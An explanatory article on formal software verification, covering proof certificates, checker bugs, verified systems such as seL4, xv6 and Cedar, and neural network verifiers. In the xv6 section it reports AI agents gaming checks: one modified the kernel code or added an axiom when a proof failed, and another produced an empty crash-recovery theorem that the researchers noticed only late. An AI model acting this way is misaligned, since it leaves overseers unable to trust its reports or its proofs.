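Ethos also has gaps, and cvc5's *Proof format* warns that its rule file does not yet include several rules. Other tools can now check cvc5's proofs. Shah and colleagues mention Logos, which is written in Lean, and Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues made Isabelle usable as an independent checker.

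### What certificates cost

Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs, partly because producing them slows the solver. With a limit of one minute per query, Z3 solved 98.0% of a set of Dafny queries, but only 66.5% when it also had to produce proofs. The rate fell much less on a set of recent Verus queries, from 99.8% to 97.7%, and hardly at all on F* queries. All the queries came from projects already verified with Z3, so its results without proofs look better than they would on new code.

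The paper's own solver, Sundance, has only 13,612 lines of code and always produces a proof. It solved 73.7% of the Dafny queries, more than Z3 did with proof production turned on but far fewer than Z3 did with it turned off. A separate tool accepted all but one of Sundance's proofs and timed out on the other. However, this tool can pass arithmetic and similar steps to other SMT solvers, which must then be trusted too.

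Philipp's results suggest that this checking can take moderate effort and time. AI agents wrote an extension of Z3 that produces certificates and two separate checkers, one proved correct in Isabelle and the other in Verus. A person reviewed the specifications but none of the code or proofs. The system certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Verus programs and confirmed that each query followed from Verus's intermediate representation of the program. Together, these steps took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus itself.

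The ratio varied widely, though, and for one program checking took about seven times as long as verification. The 20 programs were small examples and the checkers themselves. The agents designed the certificate format around these programs, so other Verus code may contain steps that the format does not cover. The translation from Rust to the intermediate form, which contains the three Verus bugs, also remains in the trusted base.

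### Checkers can fail too

A checker is smaller than a solver, but it can still be wrong. Philipp found errors in three established checkers for proofs about Boolean formulas. One of them, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause without justification, so it accepts false proofs that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable. Another, drat-trim, reads −010 as an octal number, which turns variable 10 into variable 8 and creates a contradiction that isn't in the formula.

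A proof that a checker is correct does not cover everything around the checker. An early version of one of Philipp's checkers still passed verification after its two exit calls were deliberately swapped. The altered checker correctly decided whether each certificate was valid, but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents later extended the proof to cover the choice of message.

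A certificate can also be valid for a different problem from the one the verifier posed. Verifiers often give a solver a temporary assumption, run a query and then withdraw the assumption. Suppose a verifier checks the limiter first with armed false and then with armed true. Philipp found that Sundance ignored the commands that withdraw assumptions, so in the second check it would keep both assumptions, which contradict each other. It would then report "unsat" whatever the limiter did, and its certificate would be correct for the combined problem. Sundance's developers plan to fix this. A checker can catch such errors if it reads the original query instead of relying on the solver's version.

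### Bugs outside the proofs: lean-zip and CompCert

In April 2026, a programmer tested how well a verified program stands up to attack. The program was lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. (On its own, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that changes nothing.)

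*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. In about 19 hours, the agent's fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the code compiled from Lean, but *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two faults elsewhere:

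- **The archive reader:** This part of lean-zip opens ZIP files and had no theorems. It reads the size of the compressed data from the file and tries to reserve that much memory without comparing the number with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes therefore crashes the program.
- **The Lean runtime:** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reads far more data than fits into the 23 bytes and overwrites other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending.

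The second fault was an overflow like the one in binary search. It was in C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses and no proof covers.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs are only partly responsible for it. Lean itself prevents many memory errors, and even the unverified archive reader caused none except through the runtime. Looking for inputs that lean-zip compresses or decompresses incorrectly would test the theorems better.

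The article compares this with a 2011 study of compilers that used Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's behavior. The study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization passes but found some in its front end, which was unverified at the time. This is stronger evidence for proof than the lean-zip experiment, because the tests looked for wrong translations, which the proof rules out.

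### Gaps in the SP1 proofs

SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor, so others can check the result without rerunning the program. In October 2025, its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified its core in Lean, covering 62 processor instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), published by the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team, reports that 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

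| Instructions | Claimed | Properly proved | What was wrong with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | one theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps and branches | 10 | 7 | two had no theorem, and one excluded valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | six proofs were unfinished, and one instruction had no theorem |

The contradictory assumptions came from a copying mistake. The theorem for the comparison instruction SLTI assumed that the same table entry was both 0 and 1, so Lean accepted the proof although it established nothing about the instruction. Four of the six unfinished memory proofs also had the wrong specification, because they covered instructions that load two or four bytes but their theorems described loading one. An audit with an AI agent found both problems by listing each theorem's assumptions and conclusion and comparing them with the RISC-V standard.

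SP1 had a bug in its implementation of the jump instruction JALR. The instruction adds two numbers to get an address, and the RISC-V standard then requires the last bit to be set to 0, so a sum of 1001 means a jump to address 1000. SP1 left out that step and required the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. The theorem made the same assumption, so it did not cover the inputs that fail. The standard RISC-V test suite exposed the bug.

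SP1 crashed on the excluded inputs, so an attacker might have been able to stop the system, but this bug would not have let a false result through. Succinct Labs fixed it in the next release. SP1 had implemented SLTI correctly all along, and a valid proof was easy once the typo was corrected. None of these gaps is an error in Lean's kernel, which checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as written, so someone still has to check that the theorem states the intended property.

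### What to ask for

Someone who has to rely on a "verified" program whose proofs were found by a solver should ask for the certificate, the exact query it belongs to, and the number of holes. They should also ask for a checker that they can run and that itself reads the original query. For a proof in Lean or another proof assistant, the kernel is the checker, provided that the project includes everything needed to rebuild the proof. Gunton noted that SP1's proofs did not identify the version of SP1 they were about.

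The list of assumptions takes the most effort to judge. It should include axioms, unfinished lemmas, the conditions on each theorem, and every component without a proof. Software can help keep it complete. In Philipp's system, a tool searches the code for assumptions and unproved steps and reports an error if they don't match the published list. Lean's command `#print axioms` shows which axioms a theorem depends on and whether any of its lemmas are unfinished. It would have flagged the six memory proofs in SP1 but not the theorem for SLTI, because that theorem's contradictory conditions are part of its statement, not axioms. To check whether conditions contradict each other, a reviewer can look for one concrete case that satisfies them all, or try to prove "false" from them.

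For the 8-bit limiter, the list might have four entries: v, d and the limit of 100 use the same unit; neither input is negative; an unarmed sum never exceeds 127; and nobody has verified the compiler or the processor. An engineer who knows the vehicle can check the first three against the sensors and the code that calls the limiter.

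## Verification in rail, aircraft, operating systems and access control

### Paris Métro line 14 and the B method

Railway engineers were among the first to rely on proof for software in daily use. In the late 1980s, engineers at the Paris transport operator RATP had doubts about the software for SACEM, a new system that controls train speeds on a busy suburban line. They modelled the finished code, more than 60,000 lines of Modula-2, in the formal notation Z with help from the computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that they found about 20 unsafe scenarios and corrected them before SACEM entered service in 1989. RATP then adopted Abrial's newer B method, in which engineers prove the software as they write it.

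A B project starts with an abstract description of what the program may do. Engineers replace it step by step with more concrete versions, until a tool can translate the last one into an ordinary language such as Ada. Each version has to refine the one before. For example, the armed limiter could start as an operation that returns any r from 0 to 100:

```
r :: 0..100
```

The final version returns 100 if v + d > 100 and v + d otherwise. The tool, Atelier B, generates a verification condition, called a proof obligation in B, stating that this result lies between 0 and 100 for non-negative v and d. The logic is first-order logic with typed sets and integers. Atelier B's prover tries each obligation first, and people prove the rest. The method doesn't protect against a weak initial description, since r := 0, which always returns 0, also refines this one.

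Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 and runs without drivers. Its developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, according to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023). *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* reports that the project produced 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proof obligations. The automatic prover proved 91.9% of the obligations. People proved the other 2,250 or so in 7.1 person-months, about 15 per working day. That time excludes writing the models, and the proofs cover only the safety-critical functions.

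On another large B project, the prover automatically proved a smaller share of the obligations, 83% of 23,000. Engineers also gave it 3,000 extra mathematical rules, which they had to prove.

B proofs don't cover the compiler or the processor. Line 14 therefore uses a coded processor, which stores a check code with every value and puts the system into a safe state if the two stop matching. If a flipped bit turned 90 into 122, the new value would almost certainly not match its code.

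An RATP manager said in 1998 that the software was "almost perfect the first time", and about ten years later it was still in version 1.0 with no known bugs. CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, reports in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the train control software is still safe and reliable after more than 25 years. This record is remarkable for software of this size, although CLEARSY has an interest in reporting it and nobody can separate the effect of the proofs from that of the coded processor and a strict development process.

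Engineers have since used B for the shuttle at Roissy airport, completed in 2006, and for the controllers of platform screen doors. The door controllers meet the two strictest of the industry's four safety levels, and French authorities have qualified them. The proof guarantees the controllers' correct behavior only as long as no component fails.

### Proof in place of tests in aircraft software

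Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American and European aviation authorities accept. Its objectives, many of which concern testing, depend on how dangerous a failure would be. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the limiter's decision "armed && v + d > 100", this takes one test with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

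DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers meet some of these objectives by proof. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developer must justify every assumption. If a proof replaces the tests, it makes little sense to measure how much of the code the tests have run, so the developer must instead show that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code. The completeness requirement is meant to catch contracts as weak as the limiter's first one.

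A developer who proves a property of the source code must also show that compilation preserves it, or test the compiled code. Either way, some tests must still be run on the actual flight computer.

Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs for the A380, under the previous version of the standard. For part of the most critical software, engineers wrote preconditions and postconditions in first-order logic for individual C functions. Caveat, a tool from the French research organization CEA, computed the verification conditions and proved many of them automatically, and engineers helped with the rest. These proofs replaced unit tests, which check one function at a time, but Airbus still tested the assembled system as before.

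SPARK, the verifiable subset of Ada, has long been used in aviation. Lockheed used it for the mission computer of the C-130J transport aircraft, and Britain's air traffic control service used it for iFACTS, which helps controllers foresee conflicts between flight paths. The iFACTS code produced about 153,000 verification conditions, and SPARK's tools proved almost 99% of them automatically.

Most of those conditions only rule out run-time errors such as overflows and invalid array indices. Many industrial SPARK projects prove only the absence of these errors, because the proofs need few annotations and are largely automatic.

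### seL4

The kernel of an operating system has full control of the hardware, so a bug in it can bring down every program on the machine. Heiser (2026) notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual estimate of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, that means thousands of bugs. A microkernel is small enough to verify because it contains only what can't run outside the kernel, such as memory protection, scheduling and message passing between programs.

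A 2009 paper describes seL4, the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness (summarized in Lin 2026, *Paper Notes*). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle, whose higher-order logic let them describe the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification, a more detailed design and the C code. They proved that each lower level refines the one above it. For example, in the abstract specification the scheduler picks some thread that is ready to run, while in the C code it picks a particular one. The proof implies that the C code never crashes or triggers undefined behavior, provided that the assembly code, compiler and hardware work as assumed.

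Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 differ because they cover different work. Lin gives 11 person-years for the proof of seL4 itself. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 20 for the whole verification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts about 25, including design, programming, new tools and libraries, and expects that a second attempt would take fewer than 10.

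Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists further proofs about the seL4 kernel, including one about information flow between programs. For ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, it lists proofs that the compiled code matches the C code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted on those platforms. The group has also verified upper limits on how long kernel operations take on one older processor, the ARM11.

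Verification coverage for seL4 still varies by processor and configuration. A version for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor, has about 15% more code. In 2024 the seL4 project was still verifying this version, which it described as a large, invasive change.

According to *Isabelle/HOL*, the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts of the code. The rule of thumb above gives an expected 9 to 26 for a kernel of this size. Testing still covers the unverified parts and some assumptions that can't be formalized. The kernel has also flown on an autonomous helicopter in an American military research program, to keep untrusted software from interfering with critical functions.

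### xv6, verified as machine code

The main seL4 proof covers a single processor core and excludes devices that write directly to memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, removed both restrictions for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed for verification.

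The MachCSL framework works with the bytes of the compiled kernel, so the proof doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It combines the official formal model of a RISC-V processor with models of shared memory, the disk, other devices and power failures. In one place the C code divides by 360, and the compiler avoids the slow division instruction. Instead, it shifts the number right by three binary places, which divides it by 8, then multiplies by a constant chosen so that 45 times the constant wraps around to 1. This works only for exact multiples of 360, so the proof has to show that the number is always a multiple of 360.

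If two cores each add 1 to a counter that holds 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one increase is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock that only one core can hold at a time. In concurrent separation logic, the logic behind MachCSL, the right to use a piece of memory has exactly one owner at a time. The lock owns the counter while it is free, and a core that takes the lock owns the counter until it releases the lock. The proof can then go through that core's instructions one by one, as if no other core existed. MachCSL extends this idea to registers, page tables and devices, and Rocq checks the proofs.

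The final theorem limits what the system can print on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in response. This holds for every order in which eight cores and the devices might act. Other parts of the theorem cover files that survive a power failure. A kernel that prints nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it responds. They did not prove that one process can't learn another's data. Their model of shared memory is also stricter than the RISC-V standard, so a chip could follow the standard and still behave in ways the proof doesn't cover.

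AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs for the project in 102 days. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented servers. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, about 1.5 per 1,000 lines, which fits the rule of thumb. In one of them, creating too many links to a file made the link count overflow to a negative number, and deleting a link then crashed the kernel. The work also exposed a bug in one of xv6's user programs, one in the official processor model and one in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

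The researchers had to watch the agents closely. One agent could not prove the file-allocation function correct because a related function had a bug. In one attempt it changed the kernel's code, and in another it added an axiom, which an automatic list of axioms revealed. Later, an agent's notes showed that the crash-recovery theorem was empty, because it assumed that every reboot restored the disk's original contents. The researchers had not read that far in the notes, and found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

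They also tested the hardware model, since the proof depends on it. They ran 77 tests comparing it with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. The most serious was that the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes didn't. They corrected the model and repaired the affected proofs.

### Cedar and the comparison of access policies

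Access control rules set out which users may do what. Cedar, a language developed at Amazon Web Services, lets programmers write these rules as separate policies instead of scattering them through an application. Each policy permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Values have types such as Boolean, 64-bit integer, string and set, and a type checker can examine policies before use. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that they left out general loops and other features so that an SMT solver could decide questions about policies.

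Suppose a depot controls who may raise the speed of a test vehicle with this policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"raise", resource)
when { context.speed + context.increase <= 100 };
```

An engineer changes the condition to `context.speed <= 100 - context.increase` and wants to know whether the new policy allows anything the old one did not. Write s for the speed and i for the increase, both 64-bit integers. In Cedar an overflow is an error, and a policy that ends in an error doesn't apply. The translation therefore gives each expression either a value or the result "none", and a policy applies only if its condition has the value "true". In simplified form:

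- **old:** s + i does not overflow, and s + i ≤ 100
- **new:** 100 − i does not overflow, and s ≤ 100 − i

The solver looks for values that make "new" true and "old" false. It can find s = −2⁶³ and i = −1. Their sum is one less than the smallest 64-bit integer, so the old policy ends in an error and Cedar denies the request. The new policy compares s with 101 and permits the request.

Negative speeds make no sense here, so the engineer adds the conditions s ≥ 0 and i ≥ 0 to both policies. The solver now returns "unsat", which proves that the new policy allows nothing extra. Swapping the two policies in the query tests whether the new one allows anything less. That query is also unsatisfiable, so the policies are equivalent.

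Most real policies also depend on groups. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one policy lets every user of a to-do application create lists and view their own, and a second forbids interns from creating them. A developer merges the two into a single policy that excludes interns. The analysis returns a counterexample in which an intern named Aaron can no longer view his own lists.

For such questions, the translation uses a function that maps each user or group to the groups it belongs to. Without constraints on this function, the solver might put team A inside team B and team B inside team A, which can't happen in real data, and report a false alarm. A formula that rules out such cycles for all groups would need a quantifier, and the solver might then return "unknown". Cedar's translation avoids the quantifier by stating the rule only for the finitely many users and groups that the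 policies can refer to.

Researchers at first proved this translation correct only on paper. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved it correct in Lean, along with a method for turning the solver's answers into concrete examples. If the solver is correct and answers "unsat", the property holds for every well-formed request. If it answers "sat", the method produces a real request that violates the property. The "sat" case was harder because a solver's answer assigns groups to infinitely many possible users, while Cedar's data is finite. The method keeps the solver's assignments for the users and groups that matter and gives all others no groups.

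The proof has 21,747 lines and took 505 hours. An earlier attempt in Dafny covered only part of the language in about 8,000 lines and was hard to maintain. With the Lean version in place, Torlak wrote and verified five kinds of analysis, including the comparison above, in one working day.

Other Lean proofs cover Cedar itself. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) lists theorems that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that a policy accepted by the type checker never causes a type error.

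These proofs are about a Lean model of Cedar, but the software that AWS runs is written in Rust. Developers compare the two on random inputs every day. Such tests had found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar by 2024. *Lean*, a presentation on the proof assistant, notes that users must also trust the solver and the code that generates its input.

Two AWS services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access, use Cedar, and the analysis runs in production. In a trial on eight sample applications, typical queries took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analysis found redundant or overshadowed policies in three of the applications. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar at its entry level in October 2025.

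### What the proofs cost and who accepts them

The table converts the published figures into working time per line of code, assuming 160 hours a month. For xv6 it assumes that both researchers worked eight hours on each of the 102 days.

| System | Time spent on proof, per line | Share of automation | Who accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Métro line 14 | 48 seconds, without writing the models | 92% of proof obligations | the operator and French authorities |
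| Aviation software in SPARK | no comparable figure | almost 99% of conditions for iFACTS | aviation authorities |
| seL4 | 2.4 hours | people guided the proofs in Isabelle | each organization that uses the kernel |
| xv6 | at most 15 minutes, plus 45 cents for AI | AI agents wrote nearly all proofs | anyone who reruns the proof and trusts the hardware model |
| Cedar's translation | 18 minutes per line of the Lean model | automatic for policy questions, interactive for the translation | AWS and Cedar's users |

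The properties differ too much for a ranking. Most of the iFACTS conditions only rule out crashes, while the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's C code does. But the table shows that a high share of automation depends heavily on design. Line 14's developers wrote their software in a form that suits the prover, and Cedar's designers removed features that would have made the solver's queries undecidable. The seL4 team, by contrast, had to reason about C code full of pointers.

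In rail and aviation, an authority can require evidence and reject it, so developers have to explain their verification method as well as apply it. Cedar and xv6 don't need such approval. Anyone can rerun their proofs, but few users can judge whether the theorems state the properties they need.

### When proof is worth the cost

The traditional view is that proof is worthwhile only for code that is small, stable and critical. At seL4's rate, verifying ten million lines would take more than 12,000 person-years. Changing verified code also takes a lot of work, as the seL4 version for mixed-criticality systems shows. Proof looks cheap mainly when compared with other expensive methods. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level, which would cost about $8.7 million for seL4 and give less assurance than the proof. Ordinary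 web applications don't need such certification, so proof would not save them that cost.

Line 14 weakens the argument about size, since 86,000 lines of code is not small. The newer projects mostly weaken the argument about stability. Extending Torlak's proofs to three new features of Cedar took between a few minutes and eight days per feature. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof 26 times to a new version of xv6, although every recompilation changes addresses throughout the kernel. A typical update took an agent 35 minutes. Language models have also reduced the time proofs take in other projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a compiler proof that took four days, while a comparable proof took its author several months by hand.

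These savings are largest when the specification stays the same. The slowest xv6 update took 12.2 hours, because a new check in the code changed what one function was supposed to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that strengthening existing specifications was the slowest part of the work, and that agents were poor at inventing the abstractions that made large proofs manageable. The $3,000 does not include the time of the two researchers, who are experts in verified operating systems.

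Nobody has yet shown the same savings on a kernel with millions of lines of code, and xv6 is even smaller than seL4. For small systems, however, the effort of writing proofs is no longer a good reason to avoid verification. A team that can state precisely what its code should do, and keep that statement up to date, may now find proof practical even if no regulator asks for it.

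## Verifying neural networks and the answers of language models

A trained neural network is also a program. It usually has no loops, which makes it simpler to verify because the proof needs no loop invariants. The network multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes each sum through a simple function. But it may do this millions of times, and because training sets the weights, no programmer can explain what each one is for.

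### Encoding a small network

The most common of these simple functions is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by 0. Consider a network with one integer input x from 0 to 2, two such units and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. This gives only y ≤ 2, because the method allows for h₁ = h₂ = 1, which would require x to be 2 and 0 at once.

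An exact encoding gives each unit a Boolean for its phase. If p₁ is true, the first unit is active and passes its input on. Otherwise it returns 0:

(p₁ ⇒ x − 1 ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ = x − 1) ∧ (¬p₁ ⇒ x − 1 ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0)

The second unit has the same formula with p₂, h₂ and 1 − x. An SMT solver can now assume y > 1 and split on p₁:

1. If p₁ is true, then x ≥ 1 and h₁ = x − 1. The second unit's input is at most 0, so h₂ = 0 and y = x − 1, which is at most 1.
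2. If p₁ is false, then x ≤ 1 and h₁ = 0. The second unit's input is at least 0, so h₂ = 1 − x and y = 1 − x, which is at most 1.

Both cases contradict y > 1, so the property holds. One split was enough because the phase of one unit determined the value of the other. In the worst case, a network with n units needs 2ⁿ cases.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before 2017, exact tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 units by extending the simplex method, which SMT solvers use for linear inequalities.

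Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations one at a time, much as simplex repairs values that are out of bounds, and splits on a unit's phase only after repairing that unit five times. It also tightens bounds during the search. In the small network, for example, deriving x ≥ 1 is enough to determine the phases of both units without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the phases of all the others.

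Katz and colleagues tested their Reluplex solver on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be replaced by 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice for inputs between the tested ones.

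Z3 and CVC4 solved none of eight simple properties within a limit of four hours each, while Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Harder properties took much longer. One is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and timed out on the other four.

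Another property states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score in similar situations. It failed for 35 networks. The counterexamples were genuine, but the specification was too strict. The researchers later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice.

### Bound propagation and branching

Most of the best current tools use straight lines as bounds instead of constants. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. In the small network this gives

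h₁ ≤ x/2 and h₂ ≤ 1 − x/2.

The two x terms cancel in the sum, which proves y ≤ 1 without a split. The lines show that both units depend on the same x, information that intervals lose.

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true property. In the same network, h₁ − h₂ always equals x − 1. At x = 1 both units return 0, but the bounds also allow h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0, so they can't prove that h₁ − h₂ ≤ x − 1. If the verifier splits on the first unit's phase (active or inactive), both units are exactly linear in each case, and the proof succeeds.

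Tools therefore alternate between bounding and branching. They compute bounds for the whole problem, and if these are too loose, they split on a unit's phase or divide an input's range, then compute tighter bounds for each part. α,β-CROWN processes these parts efficiently on a graphics processor. It also adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, and adds cuts like those SMT solvers use for integers.

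### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the 2026 main track by settling 3,164 of its 3,373 problems (94%). Vibecheck, which its developers created with an AI coding agent in two months, settled 92%, and PyRAT settled 79%. These shares are not comparable with the previous year's, because the main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from the 16 listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

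| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (classifying sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (larger images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all by counterexample |
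| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within time limits that averaged less than two minutes. Reluplex had needed more than two hours per network for one property.

Most of the image problems are about local robustness, meaning that the network's label for an image must not change if every color value changes by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full range. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard this is to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but in some of its problems only a single pixel can change. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but they contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

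The simple tool SuperSimple shows how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then computes straight-line bounds, but never branches. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Scores can also hide wrong answers. On the vision transformer set, a tool called ACT reported that the property held in all 200 cases. This set excludes most images with counterexamples, so a tool that always answers "holds" would rarely lose points on it. ACT lost points for ten wrong answers on other sets. Another tool, SobolBox, only samples inputs, and its developer calls its "holds" answers unsound, yet it got full marks on two sets. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. The organizers eventually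 want to require proof certificates.

Even a correct robustness proof covers only one image and small changes to it. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One network trained for certified accuracy labeled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labeled only 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A photograph taken in fog would probably differ from every test image by more than either limit, so the proofs would not apply to it.

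### Typed languages for properties of networks

Verifiers in the competition read properties in VNN-LIB, a language modeled on SMT-LIB. Its first version had no type system, so an engineer could not say which kind of number the verifier should reason about. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, added types and gave the language a precise meaning, which they formalized in the proof assistant Agda. The property of the small network becomes:

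```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X int8 [1])
  (declare-output Y int8 [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2))
(assert (> Y[0] 1))
```

Here [1] means that the input and the output are each a single number. As in SMT-LIB, the last line states the violation. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the language doesn't convert between types. An SMT-LIB file contains the program, but here the network is in a separate file from the query, which can be the same file the finished product uses.

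The new version also supports properties that involve several networks, or two copies of one network. To check that a network is monotonic, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output, the engineer declares two copies, requires the first input to be at most the second, and asks whether the first output can be larger than the second. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity problems about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one.

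VNN-LIB describes the numbers that enter the network, which may mean little to a person. Suppose a network receives speeds divided by 200. The requirement "at most 100" then becomes X[0] ≤ 0.5, and an engineer who forgets the division proves a different property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference between meaningful quantities and a network's inputs the embedding gap.

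*Vehicle* (2024) presents a typed language that narrows the gap. The engineer writes the property in ordinary units and includes the conversion in the specification. The tool compiles the specification into forms for training and verifying the network. It can also export the verified result to a proof assistant for use as a lemma in a proof about the whole system.

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) instead uses Why3's language, WhyML, and treats each network as a function on vectors. An engineer can state, for example, that two networks' outputs never differ by more than a given amount.

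### The gap between real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, while many verifiers treat them as functions on the real numbers. The difference can be large. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Over the real numbers both results are 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different results on different machines.

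In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including ones that account for their own rounding errors. These last verifiers correctly bound what the network would compute with perfect precision, but the machine running the network computes a different result. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a malicious supplier could build one.

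In VNN-LIB 2.0, an engineer who writes the type "real" explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running network. The competition faced the same problem when tools disagreed. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it violated the property exactly in a fixed software environment. If it violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still got its points, but the other tool's proof also stood.

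Quantized networks, which use small integers instead, narrow the gap. As long as nothing overflows, integer addition is exact and its order doesn't matter. All the values in the small network lie between −1 and 2, so an 8-bit processor computes exactly what the proof describes. In larger networks the verifier must also model overflow and the rule for rounding results back to 8 bits, which it can do with an SMT solver's machine integers. Quantizing a network changes its results slightly, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the quantized version. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express a comparison of the two.

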